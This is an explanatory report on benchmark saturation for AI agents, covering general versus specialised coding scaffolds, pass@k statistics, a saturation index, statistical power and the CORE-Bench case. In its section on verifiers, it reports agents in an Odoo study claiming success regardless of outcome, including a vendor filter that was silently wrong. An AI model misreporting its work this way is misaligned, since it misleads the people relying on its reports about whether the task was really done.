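# Benchmark Saturation When General-Purpose Coding Agents Catch Up with Specialised Tools

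## Benchmarks, models and coding agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Artificial intelligence researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress. In early benchmarks for language models, the model mostly gave one response to one prompt. In many current ones, the system uses a computer to attempt a longer job, such as fixing a bug in a large program or rerunning the analysis behind a published paper. Systems that attempt such jobs are called agents, and they may take dozens of actions before they finish.

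A benchmark is useful for comparison only while its scores separate better systems from worse ones. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best systems have similar scores near the top of the scale. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation formally. Coding agents are one common cause of saturation. Companies made them for programmers, but they now do well on tests from quite different fields.

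### One task, from instruction to verdict

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program businesses use to track sales, stock, manufacturing and staff. In one task, one customer needs 40 ergonomic chairs within seven days on a budget of $12,000, and another needs 30 within ten days on a budget of $9,000. The agent has to handle both orders while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%, spending as little as possible on procurement and not changing the list price.

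The agent gets this text, login details for the database, a folder to work in and a few examples of how Odoo stores its records, but no full manual. A sensible run starts with a script that lists the chairs in stock, the parts they need, and the vendors' prices and delivery times. The agent uses the output to work out which customer should get the existing stock and how many chairs the company must make, then writes more scripts that enter the sales, manufacturing and purchase orders.

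The attempt then goes to the verifier, the test or grader that decides whether it counts as correct. Here the verifier is a program that runs separately from the agent, so that nothing about the expected answer can leak. It compares the database with a description of the correct final state to check whether the orders meet every constraint, the plan is the cheapest one, each purchase order links to the sale it serves, and the agent kept to the policy.

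The agent's closing message does not affect the verdict, because in these trials the agent almost always reported success, whatever it had done. In one task that allowed orders only from American vendors, the agent's script looked for words like "American" or "Northern" in the vendor's name and ignored the country field. The script ran without an error, but the filter was wrong. Ivanov and colleagues used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, models from 2025, so their failure rates are out of date, but the case for inspecting the database still holds. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes the same distinction between the transcript, where an agent may say that it has booked a flight, and the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists.

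Software benchmarks work in much the same way. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and its verifier runs two groups of tests on the agent's repair. Tests that failed before the repair must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. Both groups derive from the change a human developer originally made. That change is the reference, meaning the human or expert result against which the benchmark grades an attempt. The quality of a verdict depends on the rule behind it. On an airline task in another benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the rule as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result.

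### Model, scaffold and agent

A model is the trained network that produces text and selects actions. Without tools, it can only write text. The scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a loop of action and feedback. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model and scaffold together, and this report does the same. Strictly speaking, Claude Code is a scaffold and Claude Code running Opus 4.6 is an agent, though most people use "Claude Code" for both.

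The distinction matters because the same model can get very different scores. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) collects nine entries from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. All nine ran Claude Opus 4.6. The lowest, with Claude Code as the scaffold, solved 58.0% of the tasks, and the highest, with ForgeCode, solved 79.8%. This comparison calls for caution because Gorinova and colleagues work for Tessl, a vendor in this market, and because the entries come from different organisations that may have let the model use different amounts of computation. The 22-point gap is therefore not a precise measure of what a scaffold contributes, but it is large enough that a score reported with only the model's name leaves out important information.

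### What a general-purpose coding agent does

A general-purpose coding agent is one made for programming at large, with nothing added for the field under test. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are the usual examples. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, which is short:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
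2. The model replies, either with a final message or with a request to use a tool, for instance to run a shell command.
3. If the model asked for a tool, the scaffold runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until a final message arrives.

The prompt therefore grows with every step, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the prompt gets too long, the scaffold replaces it with a condensed version and continues.

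In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run them, read the errors, search for and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, and an error message can be as useful for this as a success.

Coding scaffolds are mostly simple. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source ones and finds that all those that let the model act on its own allow it to read, search, edit and run code. Seven of the 13 rely mainly on a plain loop like the one above. The scaffold in the chair example had a single tool, a command line.

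A specialised agent has a scaffold built for one field or one benchmark, and its developers put their knowledge of the field into that scaffold. They may provide fixed tools, as in Ivanov and colleagues' example of a banking agent that can only read a balance, withdraw, deposit and transfer, with checks in each tool that block forbidden transactions. They may assign roles, as in CoDA, a visualisation system in which separate agents handle specification, refinement and validation. They may also set the order of steps in advance. Agentless, a software repair system, always locates the fault, then writes candidate repairs, then ranks them, with no loop back. *El Agente Quntur*, an agent for quantum chemistry, combines detailed written skills, guided research procedures and special tools.

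Each of these devices takes some decisions away from the model. This helps if the model would often get those decisions wrong, but if it would usually get them right, the device helps little and may stop the agent from doing something sensible that the developers had not thought of. This is the basic reason to expect specialised scaffolds to matter less as models improve, although how much less has to be measured.

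The line between general-purpose and specialised agents is somewhat blurred in practice. *El Agente Quntur* (2026) uses Claude Code as its general-purpose baseline and runs it five times on each of 17 questions. Nobody wrote custom skills for that baseline, but it had web search and a set of skills for ORCA, the chemistry program that runs the calculations, so it does not quite meet the strict definition of a general-purpose agent.

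### Why programs reach beyond software

Ivanov and colleagues point out that most office work and a good deal of scientific work already happens in software such as databases, spreadsheets, browsers and business applications. A program can read and change nearly all of these, so an agent that writes programs is not limited to the tools it was given. If it needs a currency converter or a reader for an unusual file format, it can write or install one. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes code as a universal medium for reasoning and acting across different environments.

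Programs are also an efficient way to act. A single script can process a thousand records, keep intermediate results and handle unusual records differently, whereas an agent with a fixed set of tools might need a separate call for each record. Ivanov and colleagues cite an experiment in which CodeAct, an agent that acted by writing Python, had a 20% higher success rate on non-coding tasks than agents that called predefined tools.

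Coding agents can also work in fields outside software, such as scientific visualisation. Researchers in this field turn simulation data or medical scans into images with programs such as ParaView, which accepts scripts. ChatVis, a specialised agent, translates plain-language requests into these scripts. General-purpose coding agents can write them too, so Ai, Miao and colleagues (2026) could test both kinds of agent on the same 108 cases in *SciVisAgentBench*.

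Results in social science are already strong. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave two coding agents the data and code behind 54 published papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 93.4% on individual tasks and 78.0% at the level of whole papers, and it repaired broken code without help. Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, so not all general-purpose coding agents perform this well.

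General-purpose coding agents can attempt many kinds of task, but they don't do all of them well. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover scientific results from beginning to end in ten fields, and its best agent in June 2026, again Claude Code, averaged only 21.5. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) finds that specialised tools can still outperform Claude Code when they help with choosing a strategy as well as running code. In the report's data science challenges, Claude Code did better than about 46% of human submissions on average.

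### Accuracy, pass@k and pass^k

Benchmark results are usually reported as accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent solves. This figure doesn't show that the same agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in another. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and single-run accuracy varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the model's sampling to its most predictable mode did not remove the variation.

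Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") measures the chance that all k succeed.

Suppose an agent attempts one task five times and succeeds three times. The five runs form ten possible pairs, which we can use to estimate both measures for k = 2. Only one pair has two failures, so the other nine contain at least one success and pass@2 is 0.9. Three pairs have two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3.

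| k | Groups of k runs | At least one success | pass@k | All successes | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.1 |

In general, with n runs of which c succeed, and writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

A benchmark averages these values over all its tasks.

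Putting the observed success rate of 0.6 into the formula for independent attempts, instead of counting, gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2, which is too low. This shortcut in effect lets the same failed run fill both places in a pair, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that it consistently underestimates pass@k. The counting method is right on average over many evaluations, but any single estimate can still be misleading. In the example, a pass@3 of 1.0 means only that every group of three past runs includes a success, since just two runs failed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against confusing such groups of past runs with future attempts. If the agent's true success rate were 0.6, it would fail all three new attempts about 6% of the time.

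The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Pass@k suits programming problems where tests can identify a good answer among several. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer needs the right answer the first time.

Agents with the same accuracy can also differ on the two measures. If one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and another has a 60% chance of solving each task, both have an accuracy of 60%, but pass^5 is 60% for the first and about 8% for the second. Real agents fall in between. For example, Bjarnason and colleagues tested the model Devstral-2 in a minimal scaffold and measured an average accuracy of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

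### How a benchmark loses its use

Benchmarks were saturating before coding agents appeared. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs for testing image recognition, the best score reached 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points the next year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks described in *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024), and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, have also saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report an MMLU score.

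Agent benchmarks often follow the same pattern. When a benchmark is published, ordinary agents do badly on it, and an agent with a purpose-built scaffold gets the best score. On *CORE-Bench* (2024), for example, the benchmark's own agent led at first by solving 22% of the hardest tasks. A year or two later, a general-purpose coding agent with a newer model scores as well or better. Other agents with comparable models then reach about the same level, until the differences between them are smaller than the noise. By autumn 2026 this had happened at the top of three prominent leaderboards, where *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found no significant difference between any two neighbours in the top ten. Researchers usually respond by dropping the test and building a harder one, which *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues,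 2026) calls "retire-and-replace".

The early and later agents differ in both their scaffolds and their models, and the models are often two years of progress apart, so this pattern does not prove that the specialised scaffold was never worth building. Separating the two effects requires running both scaffolds on the same model.

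## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

Researchers define "saturated" in several ways, so a benchmark can be saturated by one definition and not by another. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which compares 41 models on recognising what a user wants, counts a dataset as saturated when more than half of the models score above 80%. The SNIPS dataset qualifies, with 32 models above 80%, including BLOOM-7B, which scores 91.4% on SNIPS but does very badly overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead counts a benchmark as saturated when the standard deviation of scores among models of the same period falls to zero.

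The 80% rule could count a benchmark as saturated even when the leaders score 82%, 90% and 98%, which are far enough apart to rank them easily. The spread rule avoids this mistake, but real scores never have a spread of exactly zero, so the rule needs a threshold, which depends on the number of tasks.

Akhtar and colleagues take measurement noise into account. In their definition, a benchmark is saturated when two conditions hold together:

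1. The scores of the best models are statistically alike, meaning that the differences between them are no larger than noise could produce.
2. The best score is close to the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score that the benchmark allows in practice.

If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is stagnant. The definition applies to one kind of score at a time, usually accuracy, and agents that tie on accuracy may still differ in cost or reliability.

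Saturation also depends on which models are tested. *SimGuide* (2026) makes five comparisons between ways of describing a user's preferences to an agent, and repeats them on the same benchmark with three models, all fairly old now. All five comparisons gave a significant difference with Llama 3.3 70B, three did with GPT-4o, and two did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stronger models got the maximum score on so many tasks that little room remained for one method to beat another.

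### Stagnation, human level and solved tasks

LiveBench, a benchmark whose maintainers regularly replace its questions, is an example of stagnation. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the top five models all scored about 79%, within 1.09 points of each other. There were apparently still 21 points to gain, so a better model could break the tie. According to their conference slides, this happened on the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

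The difficulty is that the true ceiling may be well below 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a mathematical account of why. Let X be the prompt and Y the desired output. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. For arithmetic, the prompt determines the answer, so R* is 1. For creative writing, R* is lower because the best output also depends on the reader. Extra information, such as a document or a clarification, can remove some of the remaining uncertainty, but some may be a matter of taste that no information would settle.

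A benchmark whose leaders tie at 79% is saturated if the highest achievable score, its true ceiling, is 80%, but stagnant if that ceiling is 100%, and the leaderboard looks the same in both cases. Majumdar applied Akhtar and colleagues' measure of saturation to several types of benchmark and found that the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had ties well below the maximum, as did Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering sets with more ambiguous questions. This is consistent with a lower ceiling, but models with a shared weakness would produce the same pattern. R* doesn't give a maximum score to compare with a leaderboard either, because it is a share of information rather than a percentage of correct answers. Evidence about the ceiling has to come from elsewhere, such as checks of how often experts agree on the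 answers.

Akhtar and colleagues leave human-level performance out of their definition of saturation because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and because a benchmark can still separate models that have all passed the human level. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive environments, one agent reached human level while the standard version of the test still had more than 37 points of room. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for the model, and it also quotes an assessment that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of the levels. But the same model scored 62.7% under the standard testing harness, as Buntz (2026) reported in the trade magazine *R&D World* in September.

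OpenAI says in its announcement that Astra "saturates" this benchmark, along with ExploitBench, where it scored 100%, and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored 98%. This is a looser use of the word. A score of 100% leaves nothing to improve, so it meets the second condition, but the first condition concerns the other leaders. A single near-perfect score is evidence that one agent can solve the tasks, but if the next model scored 70%, the benchmark would still rank the two.

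A tie on a saturated benchmark also doesn't show that models are equally able. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and others, tested this with 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026. For each period, the researchers took the items that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, all of correct solutions to those items, and used its comparisons to predict how the newer models would do on harder items. The predictions had about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that assumed every new model had the average ability of the older ones. Models with identical results on the easy items therefore differed in ability, and the differences were visible in how they worked. The method is not yet reliable enough to replace a harder test. In mathematics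 and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods, and judges from late 2024 underrated the first reasoning models.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1 that anyone can calculate from a public leaderboard. The calculation uses the number of tasks n, the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, with scores written as fractions.

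The first step reduces the number of tasks to an "effective" number:

n_eff = n^α, with α = 0.5 by default

The second step estimates the standard error of each score, which is the typical size of the error that comes from testing on a limited number of tasks:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff )

The third combines the two standard errors into one for the gap:

SE_gap = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

The fourth divides the gap by its standard error, and the fifth converts the result into the index:

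R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

S = exp(−R²)

If the first- and fifth-ranked models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls quickly, to 0.37 when R is 1 and to 0.02 when R is 2. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that. The formula suits accuracy and similar averages, but measures such as pass@k need their own estimate of noise.

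Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best scores 76%. The table shows the index for the default α and for α = 1, which counts every task in full.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of tasks | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 12.4 points | 2.6 points |
| R | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| S | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Label | very high | low |

The same leaderboard thus gets nearly opposite labels, depending on a setting that the data do not determine. Under the default setting, 500 tasks count as about 22, and the fifth model's gap to the leader would be significant by the usual test only if that model scored below about 53%.

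Akhtar and colleagues chose an α below 1 so that the size of the test would not dominate the result. Related tasks also give less information than independent ones, which is a statistical reason to count fewer tasks than a benchmark contains. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on real benchmarks. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. DROP is therefore equivalent to about 1,030 independent questions, which would correspond to an α of about 0.76. The same calculation gives about 0.84 for MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in ten languages, and 0.98 for RACE-H, another reading test. The default α would reduce DROP to 98 questions, far fewer than the clustering justifies.

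Leaderboard scores also contain noise from sources other than sampling error. Organisations may have tested the models in different ways, and agents' results vary from run to run, so the real uncertainty is larger than α = 1 implies. This could justify a wider margin of error, but there is no particular reason for that margin to depend on the square root of the number of tasks.

Akhtar and colleagues' five worked examples show how much the choice matters. The benchmarks cover mathematics (Math-500), programming (LiveCodeBench), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and a mixture of subjects (LiveBench). The last column gives their figures recalculated with α = 1.

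| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap, first to fifth | S, α = 0.5 | S, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Setting α = 1 keeps the five benchmarks in the same order, which is reassuring, but changes their labels. Three count as highly saturated under the default setting, but only LiveBench does with α = 1, and only barely. Math-500 drops to "low" even though its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which almost anyone would call saturated. So α = 1 is not simply the correct setting either.

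The labels are part of the trouble. Akhtar and colleagues consider the top models statistically similar when R is below 1.96, but an R of 1.96 gives an S of only 0.02, so a benchmark can meet their criterion for a tie and still be labelled "low saturation". This happens with Humanity's Last Exam, where R is 1.23. They also describe TruthfulQA's 6.7-point gap as larger than the uncertainty, although their table gives a standard error of 8.6 points.

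A thought experiment makes the same problem clearer. Suppose five models have exactly the same ability and their scores differ only through independent sampling noise. The gap between the best and worst of them will average about 1.6 standard errors, which gives an S of about 0.07. With α = 1, the index would usually describe this perfect tie as low saturation. If the five are instead the best of twenty equal models, the average gap is about 0.8 standard errors and S is about 0.5. The index thus depends on how many models people have submitted, as well as on how similar the leaders are. (Real models tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes the gaps somewhat smaller than this.)

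Finally, Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling in S, rather than estimating the ceiling separately. The top score is therefore at the ceiling by definition, and S measures only the first condition. LiveBench, for example, gets a higher S than Math-500 even though its top score is about 20 points lower. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high S can occur at a low level of performance. The index is a reasonable way to sort many benchmarks by how tightly their top scores are bunched, but calling one saturated also requires looking at the scores themselves and, ideally, the results for each task.

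### Why gaps vanish near the ceiling

Whether a benchmark can separate two systems depends on its statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, note that researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks this takes. At the usual 5% significance level and with one attempt per task, it comes to

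n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the true difference in accuracy and V is the variance of the difference on a single task.

If two agents have true accuracies of 95% and 97% and each attempts its own random set of tasks, the results are unpaired, and V is the sum of the agents' variances, 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0766. With δ = 0.02, the formula gives about 1,500 tasks for each agent, so SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, would be far too small.

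If both agents attempt the same tasks, an analyst can compare them task by task. Tasks that both solve or both fail then add almost nothing to the noise, which depends mainly on d, the share of tasks that only one agent solves. In this paired case, V = d − δ². If the agents disagree on 4% of the tasks, about 780 tasks are enough. In the best possible case, the stronger agent solves everything the weaker one does, so they disagree on only 2% of the tasks and 385 are enough.

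Real results usually lie between these extremes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance was typically about p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. That is roughly half the unpaired variance, so distinguishing an agent with 95% accuracy from one with 97% would take around 750 shared tasks. Paired comparison is impossible when a leaderboard publishes only total scores, because nobody can see which tasks the agents disagreed on.

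As accuracy approaches 100%, noise shrinks, but the differences between agents shrink faster. At 50% accuracy, an unpaired test would need about 9,800 tasks to detect the same two-point difference, more than it needs near the ceiling. An agent that makes half as many errors as another is much better at any level, but its lead is 25 points when the other agent scores 50% and one point when the other scores 98%. The table shows how many tasks it takes to detect a halving of the error rate with 80% power.

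| Accuracies | Gap | Tasks per agent, unpaired | Shared tasks, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 25 points | 55 | 24 |
| 80% and 90% | 10 points | 200 | 71 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | 430 | 150 |
| 96% and 98% | 2 points | 1,140 | 385 |
| 98% and 99% | 1 point | 2,300 | 780 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 0.5 points | 4,700 | 1,560 |

A test that was large enough when agents solved half of its tasks can become too small to detect further improvements as scores rise. Card and colleagues found this in language benchmarks in 2020. SST-2, which tests whether a sentence is positive or negative, had 1,821 items and a best score of 97.2%. They estimated that it could reliably detect only improvements of about 1.0 point or more, but papers that claimed a new record had improved on their baselines by an average of 0.57 points.

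*PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-item benchmark for routing requests in twelve languages, has the same problem. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of the items. At a stricter significance level of 1%, the smallest difference it can detect among them with 80% power is also 3.6 points, so practically every disagreement would have to favour the same system. The largest actual gap is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, so the smallest detectable difference within a language is much larger, and *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language.

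Repeated attempts can make smaller differences between models detectable. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, giving each model ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, Wang estimates that two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. This estimate falls to 8 points with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 points with both pairing and averaging over repeated attempts.

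Averaging over repeated attempts reduces only the variation between attempts. The benchmark's developers could have chosen other tasks, which might have suited a different model, and repeated attempts don't reduce that source of noise. They also can't separate two agents that both solve every task every time.

### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues used their index to measure how common saturation is. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, dealt only with text, and had public documentation, clear scoring and a usable leaderboard. They then added some highly cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps, for example in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the final 60 benchmarks, and a second person reviewed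 each entry. Only four of the 60 clearly test agents: SWE-bench, τ-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of these reached 0.9. These counts use the default α, and a stricter calculation would find fewer ties, but the scores are also a snapshot, and some came from models such as o3 and Grok 4, which newer models have since overtaken. "Nearly half" is best read as a rough indication that the leading models often score close together. It does not mean that models have mastered half of all benchmarks, since the index does not check whether scores are near the maximum.

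Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, treats the trend as suggestive and not as a law of benchmark ageing. Age did have one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included all the properties. Popularity mattered less, and citations were no longer significantly linked to saturation once Akhtar and colleagues controlled for age.

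The other consistent effect in the regression was that larger tests had lower saturation. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because the formula for S includes n. For scores of 80% and 76%, as in the example above, S is 0.97 with 50 tasks, 0.90 with 500 and 0.72 with 5,000. The regression would therefore show an effect of test size even if size had no influence on the scores. The advice to build larger tests is still sound, but it follows from sampling statistics and would hold without the evidence from the 60 benchmarks.

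Many developers keep their test questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from this and rejected the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. This conclusion is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, and a comparison with so few could miss even a large benefit. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, that result would occur by chance about 6% of the time, given 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60.

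The evidence on answer formats is better. Akhtar and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, with 31 that had open-ended ones, and again found no meaningful difference in the share that were saturated. The two groups were of similar age. With groups of this size, the comparison could still have missed a difference of 20 percentage points, but the result counts against the idea that open-ended answers are enough to keep a benchmark useful.

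Other comparisons are harder to interpret because the groups differ in age. English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Benchmarks with known defects, such as wrong answers or contamination, were also more often saturated, and were about 21 months older. Defects may make a test easier to exploit, or people may have had longer to find defects in older benchmarks. Benchmarks written by experts showed less saturation than others of comparable age. This makes expert writing one of the more promising design choices in the study, though the comparison is observational and can't establish that expert writing caused the difference.

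Akhtar and colleagues suggest that benchmarks become saturated through exposure, as developers repeatedly tune their models against the same test until the scores converge. They acknowledge that their data do not establish this. Older benchmarks were also designed to challenge much weaker models, so general progress would have pushed scores towards the ceiling even if nobody had tuned for them. Older benchmarks would be more saturated under either explanation, so data from a single point in time cannot distinguish between the two.

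The selection favours benchmarks that developers reported often, but developers later stop reporting some of them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* points out that they may stop because of cost, strategy or positioning, so a missing score does not prove saturation. Once developers stop reporting a benchmark, the top five models on its leaderboard may also all be from an earlier generation, and their similar scores are then weak evidence about the best current models.

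Developers could answer the question about private tests more directly with an experiment. They could write one large set of tasks, divide it at random into public and private halves, and track the scores on both for several years. The two halves would start with the same age, style and average difficulty. If models later did better on the public half, exposure would be the likely reason.

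## How CORE-Bench was solved with a general coding agent

CORE-Bench is an unusually well-documented case of a general-purpose coding agent overtaking a specialised one. Mostly the same researchers, centred on Princeton University, built the benchmark, its specialised agent and the leaderboard that compared the two agents, and later published an audit of the benchmark's tasks.

### What CORE-Bench Hard asks

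*CORE-Bench* tests computational reproducibility, which means getting a paper's results again by running its code on its data. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the required libraries, work out which command to run, run it, and search the output for answers to the task's questions. One question asks for a neural network's accuracy after ten rounds of training, and another for a correlation shown in a plot of indoor air quality. A task counts as solved only if every answer is right.

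Reproducing a paper's results is often hard for people too. AI Snake Oil's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, a post by the benchmark's developers, mentions a 2022 challenge in which experts tried to reproduce a set of machine learning papers using their code and data, and failed on over a third.

The test set has 45 tasks, each based on a different paper in computer science, medicine or social science. The developers took the papers from CodeOcean, a site that hosts research code in runnable form, and kept only those whose results they could reproduce themselves with a simple command in under 45 minutes. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* criticises this as a bias towards projects that were already reproducible. Some bias was hard to avoid because the developers needed known answers to grade against, but it makes a high score weak evidence of how an agent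 would do on badly packaged research code.

In 2024 the developers first tried AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. With GPT-4o it solved three of the 45 tasks, or 6.7%. They then spent a few days reading its failures on a separate set of 45 papers and modified AutoGPT into a specialised agent, CORE-Agent. The main addition was a program that checked whether the agent had submitted its answers in the right format. The other changes were hints in the prompt, such as to decide which libraries the code needs before running it, or to use a particular tool to extract text from PDFs. CORE-Agent averaged 21.5% over three runs with GPT-4o, the best result at the time. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, the changes raised the score from 2.2% to 16.3%.

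The developers guessed that agents with stronger models would need fewer such changes. The test of that guess came about fourteen months later.

### Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds

By then CORE-Bench Hard was part of HAL, a public leaderboard that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues set up to compare agents under equal conditions (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). HAL ran many models in the same scaffold, so that differences in score would reflect the models. For CORE-Bench Hard, the scaffold was a version of CORE-Agent built on smolagents, a library that makes it easy to swap models.

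In late November 2025, HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, below the older Opus 4.1's 51%. A few days later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code. The team spent three days checking, and Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, confirmed a score of 78%.

Some of the remaining failures were caused by problems with the benchmark. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks with faulty grading and removed one task because its data was no longer on the web. These corrections raised the score from 35 of 45 tasks (78%) to 42 of 44 (95%), and on 3 December the team declared the benchmark solved. HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually validated score for this run only, so the fair comparison between the scaffolds uses their uncorrected scores, 78% and 42%.

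"Solved" here describes only one agent's result. The benchmark was not yet saturated, because the next-best result was 62% and the fifth-best was 44%, a gap wide enough to rank the agents.

The gap between the scaffolds was also much smaller for other models, according to HAL's pages for *Claude Code* and *CORE-Agent*. The table uses the better of CORE-Agent's two reasoning settings for each model, as Kapoor did.

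| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Gain from Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | 35.6 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | 17.8 points |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 13.3 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run on 45 tasks. In an unpaired comparison, only the gap for Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than sampling noise, at about 3.7 standard errors. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but changing its reasoning setting within CORE-Agent moved its score by the same amount, so the disadvantage may not be real. Still, the score change from switching to Claude Code was 44 points more favourable for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4.1, a difference of about three standard errors, so the scaffold's benefit did depend on the model.

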